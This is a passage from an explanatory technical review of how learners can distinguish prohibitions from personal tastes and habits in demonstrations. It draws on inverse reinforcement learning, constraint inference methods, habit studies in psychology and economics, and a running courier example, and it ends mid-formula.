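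None of the simulated demonstrators had a habit, though. Each computed a plan from its reward, however badly, so the experiment doesn't show that the method would recognise a courier who has stopped planning. Assuming people are close to optimal is also risky with habits, because a routine that was sensible when the builders were in the yard may be a poor one now. Knowing the goal in some tasks is more promising. If the depot once offered a prize for the fastest delivery and the courier still went round, the learner could rule out a mild dislike of cobbles and look for a habit or a rule.

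A slightly wrong assumption about how people decide can also make the inferred reward function very inaccurate. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where they rank all possible behaviour identically, to 1, where the rankings are opposite. They proved that if the learner is even slightly wrong about how quickly the person discounts later rewards, or about where actions lead, it can't guarantee a distance below 0.5, which is about what two unrelated reward functions would score.

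One of their examples, with numbers added, shows how potential shaping causes this. A courier can go straight to the office or stop at a kiosk on the way. The learner believes that rewards lose 10 per cent of their weight with each step, but the courier's true discount rate is 11 per cent. An altered reward adds 900 points to the step that leads to the kiosk and takes 1,000 off the step that leaves it. These changes cancel at the learner's rate, since 0.9 × 1,000 is 900, so the learner can't rule out the altered reward. At the true rate, the kiosk route gains 10 points, because 0.89 × 1,000 is only 890. A robot that used the altered reward with the true rate could stop at the kiosk every day for no reason.

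This is a worst case, and few couriers feel that strongly about kiosks. Skalse and Abate note that ruling out some reward functions in advance might weaken the result, provided the true one is not ruled out. They also report that misjudging how noisily a person chooses does no harm by their measure, because it scales all the rewards by the same factor and leaves the ranking unchanged. But a learner comparing a ban with a strong dislike needs to know how strong the dislike is, and that estimate still depends on the noise level.

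In simulations, Chan, Critch and Dragan (*Human irrationality*, 2021) found that treating a systematically biased person as merely noisy can be worse than ignoring their behaviour and keeping the initial guess about their preferences. Identifying the right type of bias helped even when its assumed strength was wrong. With the right model, a biased person's behaviour could reveal more about their preferences than a rational person's. In their driving example, a rational driver behaves the same way whether or not they like speed, while a short-sighted driver who likes speed starts to overtake, which reveals the preference. A strong habit is less helpful, because the courier takes the same route whatever they want that day.

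### Making the result worthless

Psychologists test for habit by changing the value of an action's result, which they call outcome devaluation. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes the standard version, which Adams and Dickinson developed with rats in the early 1980s. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenter then makes the pellets unattractive, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by pairing them with a drug that causes nausea. Then the rat goes back to the lever.

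The lever delivers no pellets during this last stage. If it did, the rat could learn that pressing now leads to something unpleasant, and would press less whether or not it had a habit. Without pellets, the rat can press less only if it remembers that the lever produced them and knows that it no longer wants them. Rats with moderate training do press less, but extensively trained rats in the classic experiments kept pressing, so researchers call their behaviour a habit.

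Long training doesn't always have this effect. *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* (2022) reports that even after at least 100 sessions, rats trained to press for alcohol pressed less when they had just drunk some. Over time, some rats became less sensitive to recent drinking, and others became more sensitive.

Producing habits this way in people has been harder. When de Wit and colleagues wrote, only one published experiment had succeeded. Its 31 participants pressed keys for two kinds of snack and then ate one kind until they no longer wanted it. Those who had trained for three days then pressed more for the unwanted snack than those who had trained for one day.

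De Wit and colleagues tried in five experiments to produce stronger habits through longer training, and failed each time. Two of the experiments were attempts to repeat the snack study. In another, 74 students learned to press a foot pedal to avoid an unpleasant shock to the left or right wrist. One group saw each warning signal twice during training and the other saw it 33 times. The researchers then disconnected one wrist from the machine, told the students so, and measured habit by counting how often they still pressed the pedal for that side.

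These failures don't show that people lack habits, since a few dozen trials, or even three days of training, provide far less practice than years of the same commute. The researchers suggest that the test may not detect the effect of longer training in people. Another standard test, contingency degradation, changes the link between action and result so that responding now prevents the reward. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, found that it didn't reveal trained habits either. *Does time pressure reveal habits?* (2026) compared devaluation with a test that changes which response is correct, both under time pressure, and got different results. However, different people took the two tests, and there is no agreed amount of training that makes a habit.

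A positive result can also mislead. De Wit and colleagues point out that someone may persist because their habit is strong or because their ability to act on goals is weak, and the test can't separate the two. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues add in *The evaluation of devaluation* (2026) that an action the person still performs for a reason looks like a habit if the experimenter hasn't fully removed the value of the outcome.

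To run the test on the courier, an experimenter could replace the cobbles with smooth paving, show it to the courier, and watch the route on the following mornings. A courier who disliked the rattling trolley would start to cross, and one with a habit would keep going round. A courier who was obeying the sign would also keep going round, so the experimenter would have to take down the sign as well. The test also assumes that the experimenter knows the reason for the detour. That reason is easier to identify for lever pressing in a bare box, which has few rewards besides the pellets, than for a courier, who might go round for the sunshine.

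### Runs of the same choice

Economists face this problem without laboratory experiments. People who bought a brand last week are more likely to buy it this week, and James Heckman distinguished two reasons for such patterns. One is state dependence, which includes habit, where the past choice itself makes the same choice more likely next time. The other is heterogeneity, where people have different lasting tastes and keep acting on them.

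Counting how often someone picks each option can't distinguish a habit from a choice, but looking at the order of the picks sometimes can. Suppose Nora and Tom each buy tea once a week, choosing between brands A and B.

| Shopper | Twelve weeks of purchases | Total | Switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | A A B B B A B A A B B A | 6 of A, 6 of B | 6 |
| Tom | A A A A B B B B B B A A | 6 of A, 6 of B | 2 |

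From the totals alone, a model would infer that both shoppers like the brands equally. Nora's record fits this, because someone with no lasting preference who chose afresh each week would switch about half the time. If Tom chose this way too, every order of six As and six Bs would be equally likely. Only 12 of the 924 possible orders have two switches or fewer, so a record like his would occur about 1.3 per cent of the time. Tom's last purchase, or something connected with it, therefore seems to influence his next.

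This comparison works only within one person's record. In a hypothetical town, half the shoppers buy A 90 per cent of the time, the other half buy it 10 per cent of the time, and nobody has a habit. If an analyst pools all the purchases, 82 per cent of those made right after an A are also A, compared with 18 per cent of those made right after a B. The difference comes entirely from the mixture of tastes, though it looks like strong habit.

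Tom's own record could also be misleading. Rawat and Rust say economists usually attribute the apparent randomness in people's choices to things the person can see and the researcher can't. If one of those things lasts for weeks, it produces runs of the same choice. For example, Tom may have had a guest who drank only B.

A recorded price change can help distinguish habit from choice. Suppose B was discounted only in week five. A shopper with fixed tastes might buy it that week but would have no reason to keep buying it once the price went back up. If shoppers like Tom regularly stay with B after such discounts, the old price is still affecting their choices, most likely through the purchase it prompted. Even then, the cause may not be habit, because Tom may have tried B for the first time and found that he preferred it.

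For the courier, the sequence is no help at all, because a record of nothing but detours contains no switches.

### When the usual route closes

In February 2014, a 48-hour strike on the London Underground forced many commuters off their usual routes, as roadworks would force the courier to take a different route. The strike closed 171 of the network's 270 stations for at least part of that time. In *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015) used travel-card records from the four weeks around the strike to see what people did when their usual route reopened. The paper later appeared in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, but the figures here come from the 2015 version.

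The researchers selected 18,113 commuters who had travelled in the morning rush hour on every normal working day and on at least one strike day. They identified each person's usual entry and exit stations, then compared commuters whom the strike had disrupted with those it had not, before and after the strike. The comparison group matters because some people change route in any given week, even without a strike.

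Their most informative figures come from 6,946 commuters who had made the same journey on all ten working days before the strike. A week after the strike ended, the share travelling by a different route was 1.2 to 5.4 percentage points higher among the disrupted commuters than among the others, depending on how the researchers defined disruption. They prefer the highest estimate, and in a magazine article, *The upside of London Tube strikes* (2015), they put the share who stuck with new routes at around one in 20.

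That figure treats anyone who left their usual route during the strike as disrupted, so it may include people who were more willing to change anyway. Counting only people whose own entry or exit station had closed gives 2.6 points. This reduces that problem but misses people who had to change route because a connecting station was shut. Both figures describe behaviour only one week later, so neither shows whether the new routes lasted for months.

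Larcom and colleagues argue that the commuters who switched had learned something. The published version of *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation* (Larcom, Rauch and Willems, 2017) also reports that disrupted commuters were more likely to change routes where the Underground map distorts distances most. There was some evidence that they were also more likely to change on slower lines. Two days is also very little time for a new habit to form, and some commuters alternated between the old and new routes before settling on one. One who used to start at Sydenham tried entering at Elverson Road, alternated for a time, and then kept the new route.

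The switchers had taken the same route every morning but gave it up once they had tried another, so their old routine was weak evidence of what they wanted. A learner that treated their repetition as a settled preference would have been wrong. But ignorance explains the switch as well as habit does. Like Alice, who didn't know that the buildings around the bakery were unlocked, these commuters may have been choosing sensibly among the routes they knew.

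Larcom and colleagues doubt that the effort of searching fully explains why people hadn't looked for a better route earlier. Disrupted commuters, including those who went back to their old route, saved an average of about 20 seconds per journey. Using another study's estimate of how much people dislike commuting, the researchers calculated that trying one new route for a day would have to cost more than £380 to justify not trying it. This suggests that people explore too little, perhaps out of habit or because they expect the alternatives to be worse than they are.

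The much larger group who returned to their old route reveal less, since a commuter who goes back because the old route is best leaves the same record as one who goes back out of habit. To tell the two apart, the researchers would have needed to make the old route clearly worse and see who still took it.

### What a recording can show

Some of these tests need someone to change the person's situation, while others work on recordings that already exist.

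| Test | Can it run on recorded demonstrations? |
|---|---|
| Learning how the person plans | Yes, if the learner knows some of the person's goals or assumes near-optimal behaviour |
| Outcome devaluation | No. Someone has to make the result worthless, and the person has to know this before the test |
| Contingency degradation | No. Someone has to change what the action leads to |
| Counting switches in a sequence | Yes, if the person has sometimes chosen differently |
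| Looking for the lasting effect of an old price | Yes, if the record includes the price change |
| Closing the usual route | Only if a strike or roadworks happened while someone was recording |

If the courier has detoured around the yard every time for a few months, none of the recorded tests can be applied unless the robot knows what the courier was trying to achieve. If the street then closes for two days and the courier crosses the yard, an absolute ban becomes unlikely. If the courier keeps crossing after the street reopens, a lasting strong dislike becomes unlikely too. The remaining explanations are an old habit or a mistaken belief about the cobbles.

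## How do algorithms infer a prohibition when the demonstrator's goal is known?

Most algorithms that infer prohibitions take the demonstrator's goal as given. They predict how a person with that goal would behave if nothing were forbidden, and compare the prediction with the demonstrations. If the predicted behavior often includes a place the person never used, the algorithm infers that the place is forbidden. This works when the assumed goal is complete, but if the goal leaves out a dislike or a habit, the algorithm labels that as a prohibition too.

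### One ban at a time

*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) introduced the method that most later work builds on. The method needs a map of the possible moves and a reward function for the task, such as minus the distance travelled. It uses a maximum entropy model to predict what share of routes would pass through each place if nothing were banned. The algorithm then bans the place with the largest predicted share among those that no demonstration visits. It recalculates the shares with that ban included and repeats until the next ban would improve the fit to the demonstrations too little.

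The method can consider banning a place, an action such as turning left, or a feature such as cobbles, which would rule out every place that has them. It treats both what is forbidden and what is impossible as constraints, without distinguishing between them. In Scobee and Sastry's example, a general model of a car allows speeds up to 500 km/h, but one car on one road never exceeds 100 km/h because of the speed limit, and never accelerates beyond 4 m/s² because of its engine.

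The rule of banning the largest share follows from the probability of the record. For N demonstrations,

P(D | r, C) = ∏ exp(r(τ)) / Z(C)ᴺ

where Z(C) is the sum of exp(r(τ)) over all the routes that the set of bans C leaves open. The rewards of the demonstrated routes are fixed, so a ban can raise this probability only by shrinking Z(C). If a place should have carried a share m of the routes, banning it removes that share from Z(C) and makes each demonstration 1/(1 − m) times as likely. In logarithms,

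gain per demonstration = −log(1 − m)

Banning a place expected to carry 20 per cent of the routes raises the log-likelihood by 0.22 per demonstration, which makes a record of 20 demonstrations 87 times as likely. For a place expected to carry 1 per cent, the gain is 0.01, and the same number of demonstrations becomes only 1.2 times as likely. A ban on a place that appears in the record would make the record impossible, so a courier who cuts across the courtyard once in a hundred trips permanently rules it out as a candidate.

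Suppose a courier could reach the office by four routes but always takes the street. The table shows the shares that the learner predicts at each step, and the ban it picks.

| Step | Courtyard | Arcade | Car park | Street | Ban | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 15% | 5% | 30% | Courtyard | 0.69 |
| 2 | banned | 30% | 10% | 60% | Arcade | 0.36 |
| 3 | banned | banned | 14% | 86% | Car park | 0.15 |

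Scobee and Sastry prefer to stop when the gain falls below 0.1, which corresponds to about 9.5 per cent of traffic. The car park started below that threshold, at 5 per cent, but the first two bans pushed its share above it. One mistaken ban therefore makes the next more likely. If the courier takes the street purely out of habit, the algorithm infers three bans that don't exist.

The method also tends to select broad rules. If the courtyard and the arcade are both cobbled, a single ban on cobbles removes 65 per cent of the predicted routes, for a gain of 1.05, which is larger than the gain from banning the courtyard alone. A robot with this rule would avoid cobbled streets all over town on the evidence of two places.

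The algorithm adds bans one at a time because checking every combination of a few bans would take too long on a large map. Scobee and Sastry proved that bans chosen this way remove at least 63 per cent as much probability as the best set of the same size would.

The stopping rule has a weakness that more data can't fix, because its threshold applies to the gain per demonstration. If only 5 per cent of free couriers would use a place, a ban on it gains 0.05 per demonstration and never meets the threshold, even if a thousand demonstrations in a row miss the place, which would be almost impossible without a ban. But if 20 per cent would use a place, a single demonstration that misses it is enough for the algorithm to infer a ban, although four in five free couriers would have missed it too.

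### A grid and an obstacle on the floor

Scobee and Sastry first tested the method on simulated walkers crossing a 9-by-9 grid from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right by the shortest route they could. From 100 demonstrations, it correctly identified a forbidden feature, then a forbidden action, then a forbidden cell. It missed other bans, including one on moving diagonally up and to the left, because a walker heading for the bottom-right corner would hardly ever make that move even if it were allowed. A robot that relied on the learned bans to reach the top-left corner would break the ban on that diagonal move.

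False bans became rarer as the number of demonstrations grew. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the algorithm matched the recorded routes closely, but many of the bans it inferred were wrong. A close fit to the recorded routes is therefore poor evidence that the learned rules are correct.

The second test used recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on a floor that the researchers divided into cells one foot square. The researchers learned the reward from people making the same walk without the obstacle. The algorithm detected an obstacle in the middle of the floor. It marked only some of the obstacle's cells, but these were enough to make any route through the rest unlikely. It also marked three cells that were free. A lower threshold would have marked more of the obstacle but risked more such errors.

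This is the easiest kind of case for the method because nobody had to decide whether to respect the obstacle. The volunteers' tastes and habits can't have been the main reason for the detour, since the people who crossed the clear floor presumably had similar ones.

### When the assumed reward leaves something out

How much assuming a ban helps explain the demonstrations depends on how attractive the assumed reward makes the unused option. If a courier has to choose between crossing a courtyard and going round it, and always goes round, the same record leads to different conclusions under different assumed rewards.

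| Crossing compared with going round, in the assumed reward | Predicted share of crossings | Gain from a ban | Result at a threshold of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point better | 73% | 1.31 | Ban |
| 1.4 points worse | 20% | 0.22 | Ban |
| 2.9 points worse | 5% | 0.05 | No ban |
| 4.6 points worse | 1% | 0.01 | No ban |

Suppose there is no sign, and the courier dislikes the cobbles by 3.9 points. With the correct reward, crossing is 2.9 points worse than going round, so the learner predicts few crossings and does not infer a ban. But if the designer's reward includes only the minute saved, the learner uses the top row and wrongly infers a ban with high confidence, which increases with each further detour.

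A habit causes the same error, because the model treats each repetition of a routine as a new decision and its reward function has no way to represent acting without thinking.

The algorithm can also miss a real ban. If the sign does forbid crossing but the designer guesses that couriers hate cobbles, the assumed reward already explains the detours. The designer could make this mistake by estimating the reward from the courier's own earlier trips while the sign was up, because ordinary reward inference would have treated the ban as a penalty for crossing.

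Scobee and Sastry's walking test suggests that learning the reward from a period before the ban could avoid both errors. The reward would then include long-standing dislikes and routines, so the algorithm would only have to explain what changed after the ban. For the courier, this would require data from before the sign went up. Even then, if new cobbles or a new trolley arrived at about the same time, the resulting change in behaviour would look like a new rule.

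### Replacing the list with a neural network

Going through a list of places is impractical for a robot whose joints can take any angle. In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021) replaced the list with a neural network ζ(s, a), which gives a number near 1 for a permitted action and near 0 for a forbidden one. They trained it in a loop. A simulated agent first learns to collect as much of the known reward as it can under the current version of the rule. The program then compares the agent's routes with the demonstrator's and adjusts the network in the direction

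average of ∇ log ζ(τ) over the demonstrations − average of ∇ log ζ(τ) over the agent's routes

where ζ(τ) is the product of ζ over all the steps of a route. The first term makes demonstrated steps look more permissible, and the second makes the agent's steps look less so. On steps that both take, the two terms cancel. What remains is the profitable behaviour that the demonstrator avoided, and once the network forbids it the agent has to find another way. The method doesn't need a map in advance, because the agent learns from trial and error in a simulator.

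To keep the set of bans small, Anwar and colleagues subtract a small amount from the network's score for each route it marks as forbidden, so a ban is worth adding only if it helps explain the demonstrations. This makes the robot less cautious in new places, but the preference for fewer bans is the designer's choice. Real rulebooks often contain rules that nobody on a given task has a reason to break, and those rules don't help explain the demonstrations.

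The main tests used simulated robots called HalfCheetah and Ant, which earned reward for covering distance. Going backwards was easier than going forwards, but a hidden rule forbade going more than three units behind the start. Agents trained with the learned rule did as well as the demonstrator. So did a rival method adapted from imitation learning, which learned to tell the demonstrator's steps from the agent's.

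The two methods gave different results when the researchers applied the rules learned from Ant to two other robots, an Ant with two disabled legs and a simple moving point with a different task. With Anwar and colleagues' rule, the new robots again performed as well as experts. With the rival method's rule, they broke no constraints but earned even less reward than robots that ignored the rules, apparently because it forbade too much, a fault that had not shown when the rule was used to copy the original behaviour.

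The demonstrators in these tests were programs that optimized exactly the reward the learner assumed. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) instead used 40 demonstrations by a person at a keyboard for each of four simulated driving and navigation tasks. The person never violated a safety constraint. In the first task, an agent that ignored the constraints had an average violation cost of 49. With Anwar and colleagues' method, the cost was 63 under one group of settings and 43 under another, but in the second case the agent's task reward was slightly negative.

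Papadopoulos and Vouros's own method keeps the estimated value of situations unlike those in the demonstrations low, rather than inferring a ban. The agent therefore tends to avoid those situations and is rewarded for returning to familiar ones. This cut the cost to 34 in the first task and by 76 to 93 per cent in the other three. However, the agent still broke constraints that the person had always respected, and in two tasks its reward was negative. The results come from only three training runs per method and vary widely between runs, so they don't establish a ranking, but they do show that success with simulated demonstrators may not carry over to people.

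### Does the ban need to be separate from the reward?

Anwar and colleagues' method has three nested problems. The innermost trains an agent, the next sets a weight λ on breaking the current rule, and the outermost adjusts the rule's cost function c. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, noticed that the agent only ever responds to λ and c multiplied together. A cost of 2 with a weight of 3 has the same effect as a cost of 6 with a weight of 1, so the learner can drop the weight and solve

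max over c, min over π of [J(π_E, r − c) − J(π, r − c)]

Here J(π, r − c) is the total reward that behaviour π collects minus the cost c, and π_E is the demonstrator's behaviour. This is ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, except that the learner already knows most of the reward and has to infer only a correction to it.

The proof requires the set of candidate cost functions to be a convex cone, which here means that the set contains every positive multiple of each function in it. A network whose output can grow without limit meets this condition, but one whose output stays between 0 and 1 does not.

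Hugessen and colleagues compared the two approaches on five simulated robots, most of which were limited in how far they could go in one direction. The simplest version of reward correction earned about as much reward as the established three-level method and generally broke the rule less often. With several adjustments to stabilise training, it did better on both reward and violations by most of their measures. In a further test on one robot, between 20 and 80 per cent of the demonstrations contained violations, which would have made Scobee and Sastry's algorithm fail. Both approaches still kept violations close to zero.

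The researchers don't conclude that reward correction is always better, because their results varied a lot from run to run and the two approaches used different training algorithms. A follow-up by the same group, *Lane-Following with Simple ICRL*, tested reward correction on small robot cars. The known goal was speed, and the program had to learn from expert driving to stay in the right-hand lane. On a large simulated loop, it spent nearly twice as much time in the lane as a program rewarded only for speed. It also completed a few turns on a real track. The expert was another program that had access to the lane's exact position, so this wasn't a test on human driving either.

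Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, agree that reward correction is easier to learn. In their analysis, the number of samples that guarantees a given accuracy is larger for a separate constraint by a factor of

1/(1 − γ)²

where γ is the weight that each later step keeps. The factor is 100 if γ is 0.9 and 10,000 if it is 0.99. These are upper limits on what a learner might need, so the difference in practice may be much smaller. The extra samples go towards working out which unused actions would have earned more than the demonstrator's own, since only those point to a ban.

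A reward correction and a separate hard constraint can produce different behavior when the robot moves to a new setting. The correction is a finite penalty, so a change in rewards can outweigh it, as it did for the robot that crossed the courtyard once the street became slow. Yue and colleagues derive the general conditions for this failure. They also prove that the hard constraint keeps working wherever breaking the rule would increase reward in both the old setting and the new one. The proof does not cover places where breaking the rule would increase reward only in the new setting, because the demonstrations contain no evidence about those places.

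Their experiments used four small grids with forbidden cells. The learner saw a demonstrator who earned 1 point for reaching the goal, then acted in a version where the goal was worth between 2 and 15 points and random slips were twice as common. With reward correction, the learner learned faster in the original grids but entered forbidden cells in the new ones. With a separate constraint, it kept violations near zero and eventually earned as much as an expert. The guarantee does not hold for limits that allow occasional violations, though the separate constraint still works better when rewards change.

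The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because they transfer different things to the new task. Yue and colleagues keep the learned penalty at its original size. Hugessen and colleagues suggest reusing the learned cost as a constraint, with a new weight. The robot crossed the courtyard despite its penalty of 1.5. If the designer instead told it to keep the total cost at zero, training would raise the weight until going round scored higher than crossing, and the robot would go round.

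A learner can therefore use the method that takes less computation and still end up with a firm rule, but somebody has to decide that the learned penalty represents a rule, because this can't be determined from the demonstrations. If the courier merely disliked the cobbles, the robot should keep the old penalty of 1.5, and following a firm rule would make it deliver urgent parcels late for no reason. This error couldn't appear in Yue and colleagues' grids, because every cell that the demonstrator took a worse route to avoid was forbidden.

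*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) proves that sometimes no single penalty can reproduce a constraint across several tasks, even if the learner knows the reward for each one. For example, a penalty of 0.90 reproduced the porter's ration of three crossings in four when crossing was worth 2 points, but on urgent days, when crossing is worth 3, the penalty would have to be 1.90. An absolute ban is simpler because any penalty larger than the most the robot could gain will keep it out, but the designer has to supply that figure.

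### Learning without trying the forbidden route

Anwar and colleagues' agent infers prohibitions by repeatedly trying high-reward actions that the rule may forbid, which is harmless in a simulator but can cause harm on a real road. Some later methods learn instead from existing recordings, which must include behaviour that may break the rules. Zhang and colleagues' method needs only recordings of safe behaviour, and it generates higher-reward alternatives to the demonstrated routes itself.

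One program takes a short stretch of a demonstration, changes the controls slightly at random, and uses its learned model of the robot's motion to predict where the new controls would lead. It adds up the reward along the way, plus an estimate of the reward the robot could still collect afterwards. Without that estimate, a swerve that gained a little reward but left the robot stuck in a corner would look like an improvement. If the altered stretch scores higher than the original, the program treats it as an example of what the unknown rule forbids.

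Suppose the demonstrator took the best permitted route, and some alternative would have earned more. At least one step of the alternative must break the rule, because otherwise the demonstrator would have taken it. The argument doesn't identify which step, and the program trains the network to give a high average cost to the whole stretch. The learned rule can therefore cover the approach to the forbidden place as well as the place itself. This fits the argument of *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) that a learned constraint marks the states from which a violation has become unavoidable.

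A second part of the training uses the demonstrated steps directly. If a small change of direction would have earned more reward at some point, the demonstrator must have been at the boundary of something forbidden. If no small change would have helped, that point gives no sign of a boundary. Zhang and colleagues build this into the training by penalizing any learned boundary that doesn't balance the pull of the reward. When they knew the form of the rule but not its position, this principle could recover the position from a single demonstration. For HalfCheetah, the estimate was −2.98 and the true boundary was −3, but for a version of Ant, the estimate was −2.05.

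They then tested the full method on four mazes with hidden obstacles. They scored each method by the overlap between the true forbidden area and the 15 per cent of the map it ranked most suspicious, where 1 is a perfect match. The new method averaged 0.71, compared with 0.43 for the leading method that also learned from possibly unsafe recordings. On five simulated robots, it reduced violations by between 35 and 97 per cent relative to that rival. In the best case, rule-breaking steps fell from 88 to about 3 in every 1,000, and the robot lost about a tenth of its reward. Reward rose on two of the five robots.

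All this still assumes that the reward is known, which Zhang and colleagues list among the limitations of their method. If the reward omits the courier's dislike of cobbles, a more accurate model of how the courier moves won't help, because the mistake is about what the courier wants.

Other recent work also assumes that the demonstrator's goal is known. For example, *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) uses known rewards from several tasks to learn which states the expert avoids. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) does not make this assumption, and tries to learn both the demonstrators' individual preferences and the prohibitions they share.

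## Can shared rules and personal tastes be learned together?

A learner can estimate shared rules and personal tastes from the same records if the people recorded want different things. Tastes vary between people and tasks, while a rule applies to everyone, so an action that everybody avoids despite their different aims may be forbidden. However, people also all avoid an action when they share a taste or custom against it, and observing more of them does not help the learner distinguish this from a rule.

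The attraction is that the designer no longer has to write down everything each person wants, as most constraint inference requires.

### What everyone avoids

Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, write the idea as a sum:

r(s, a, z) = r_user(s, a, z) + r_share(s, a)

Here z stands for the person. The first term represents that person's own aims, and the second is the same for everyone. Lin and Brown set the shared term to a large penalty for unsafe actions and zero for all other actions.

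They also note that a reward like this can be split in more than one way. Suppose three couriers dislike crossing a cobbled courtyard by 2, 3 and 6 points. This could all be personal taste. The couriers could also share a penalty of 2 and have personal dislikes of 0, 1 and 4, or share a penalty of 50 and personally enjoy cobbles by 48, 47 and 44. All three accounts predict the same behaviour, so the learner needs another assumption to choose between them.

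The usual assumption is that strong tastes seldom coincide. Suppose one courier in five dislikes cobbles enough to avoid them on every errand. If their tastes are independent, six couriers will all avoid cobbles for this reason in about one in 15,600 cases. Under a ban, all six would certainly avoid them, so six detours are more than 15,000 times as likely under a ban as under independent tastes.

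Suppose there is also a one in ten chance that the depot has issued all its couriers rattling trolleys. The factor drops to about 10, and watching more couriers from that depot will never raise it. Watching a courier from another firm, with better wheels, would help more. But if every firm in town trains newcomers on the street route, that courier will take the street too, and the learner will mistake a custom for a rule.

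The opposite problem arises when people are under different rules. If residents may cross the courtyard and couriers may not, a learner that pools everyone's demonstrations will miss the couriers' ban because the data includes residents crossing. Liu and colleagues' survey includes a method for such mixed demonstrations that lets the constraints differ between groups.

### One rule, many errands

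A single person can also provide variety by doing several jobs. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method that learns one constraint from many tasks. In the paper's example, we would be surprised if a friend broke our plates, whether they were making toast or washing up.

The designer supplies the reward for each task. Like Anwar and colleagues' program, this one compares trained agents with the demonstrators and raises the penalty for whatever the agents do more often, but it adds up the differences across all tasks. It is limited to constraints that the demonstrators respected on every task.

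Suppose a courier walks to the office by the street, avoiding both the courtyard and an arcade that would have taken about as long as the street. From this errand alone, the program may class both as forbidden. If the courier then uses the arcade to reach the bakery but still goes round the courtyard, the program drops the ban on the arcade and keeps the one on the courtyard. A third errand for which neither route would be useful provides no further evidence about either.

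Kim and colleagues tested the method on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The robot could walk through the walls, but each step inside one counted as a violation. The demonstrations covered ten tasks, each running from the left side of the maze to a cell in the right-hand column. A constraint learned from one task included walls that did not exist and would have stopped the robot from completing more than half of the ten tasks. Learning ten separate constraints and combining them afterwards also failed. Learning a single constraint from all ten tasks at once recovered most of the real layout.

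Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) had already pooled tasks in this way in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*. Their method sampled routes that would have scored better than the demonstrated ones, treated them as unsafe, and searched for a forbidden region consistent with both sets. Kim and colleagues object that the method requires knowing the general shape of the constraint and sampling evenly from all the better routes, which is hard for a robot with many joints.

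Kim and colleagues' own method still usually can't identify the constraint exactly. They prove that it could if the learner saw as many optimal behaviours as there are combinations of situation and action. None of these behaviours could be a mixture of the others, and the constraint would have to restrict the demonstrator in each. Even a grid of 25 cells with five possible moves would need 125 such behaviours. They consider this too demanding, so they also prove a weaker result. If the tasks are a random sample of those the robot will face, with enough of them the robot will be almost as safe as the demonstrators on average. Halving the permitted error takes about four times as many tasks.

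All of this depends on the rewards that the designer supplied. The maze demonstrators were programs that optimised exactly those rewards, so they had no tastes for the designer to overlook. A human courier who hates cobbles will avoid them on every errand. If every reward leaves out this dislike, cobbles can be mistaken for forbidden ground, and more errands only make the mistaken ban look more certain. Varied tasks can show that a place is allowed when a single errand gave no reason to visit it, but separating a person's lasting taste from a rule requires demonstrations from other people.

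### Staying within what people have done

*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* presents a more cautious method called CoCoRL, which requires no information about what the demonstrators wanted. It assumes only that they all kept within the same limits, and it lets the robot do anything that amounts to a mixture of what they did.

Suppose there are limits on how often couriers may cross the courtyard and how long they may use a loading bay, but the robot doesn't know the limits. Anna averages three crossings and 10 minutes in the bay per week. Ben never crosses and averages 50 minutes. A robot that copied Anna one week and Ben the next would average 1.5 crossings and 30 minutes. If the limits apply to these averages and both couriers are within them, the robot is too. But the robot can't assume that three crossings and 50 minutes would be allowed, because nobody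 has shown that combination.

In symbols, f(π) lists the average totals for behaviour π, such as crossings and minutes, and π₁ to πₖ are the demonstrated behaviours. The set that the method treats as safe is

S = { π : f(π) = λ₁ f(π₁) + … + λₖ f(πₖ) }

where the weights λ are zero or more and add up to 1. The paper proves that everything in S is safe, provided the demonstrations were safe and each limit applies to a weighted sum of these totals. It also proves that S is as large as it can be. For any behaviour outside S, there is some combination of aims and limits under which every demonstrator did the best they could and that behaviour breaks a limit.

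This second result shows what the learner loses by not knowing the rewards. If no courier crosses the courtyard, every mixture of their behaviour has zero crossings, so the robot never crosses either. It avoids the courtyard whether the couriers were obeying a sign, disliked the cobbles or had never tried crossing. The safety guarantee holds in each case, but the robot learns nothing about which explanation is true.

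Kim and colleagues criticise CoCoRL for making the robot replay earlier behaviour, which could work very badly on a new task. The grid experiments partly support this criticism. CoCoRL's results were identical to those of a simple method that picked the best of the demonstrated behaviours, until the researchers changed how reliably moves worked. The simple method then became unsafe. CoCoRL stayed safe throughout, which none of the methods based on inferring rewards did.

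In a driving simulator, CoCoRL learned from cars turning left and right at a crossroads and then had to go straight on, which no demonstration had shown. It could do this because the mixtures applied to general quantities such as speed, position and heading, so a new manoeuvre could fall within them. With about 200 demonstrations, CoCoRL drove safely and well. With fewer, it sometimes failed to find any acceptable behaviour, and the car defaulted to standing still before the junction. The reward-based methods mostly avoided crashes, but they broke speed limits and drove too close to other cars. These violations were much more frequent on the new task, probably because the learned penalty was no longer the right size.

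### Grouping walkers by taste

*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* presents MOCI, a method that aims to learn people's tastes as well as the shared rule. It takes unlabelled routes from people with different tastes. The designer has to specify how many kinds of taste there are, but not who has which.

MOCI describes each taste by a set of weights w on features of the ground, such as grass or rock. Under taste k, a route τ that avoids the forbidden set C has probability

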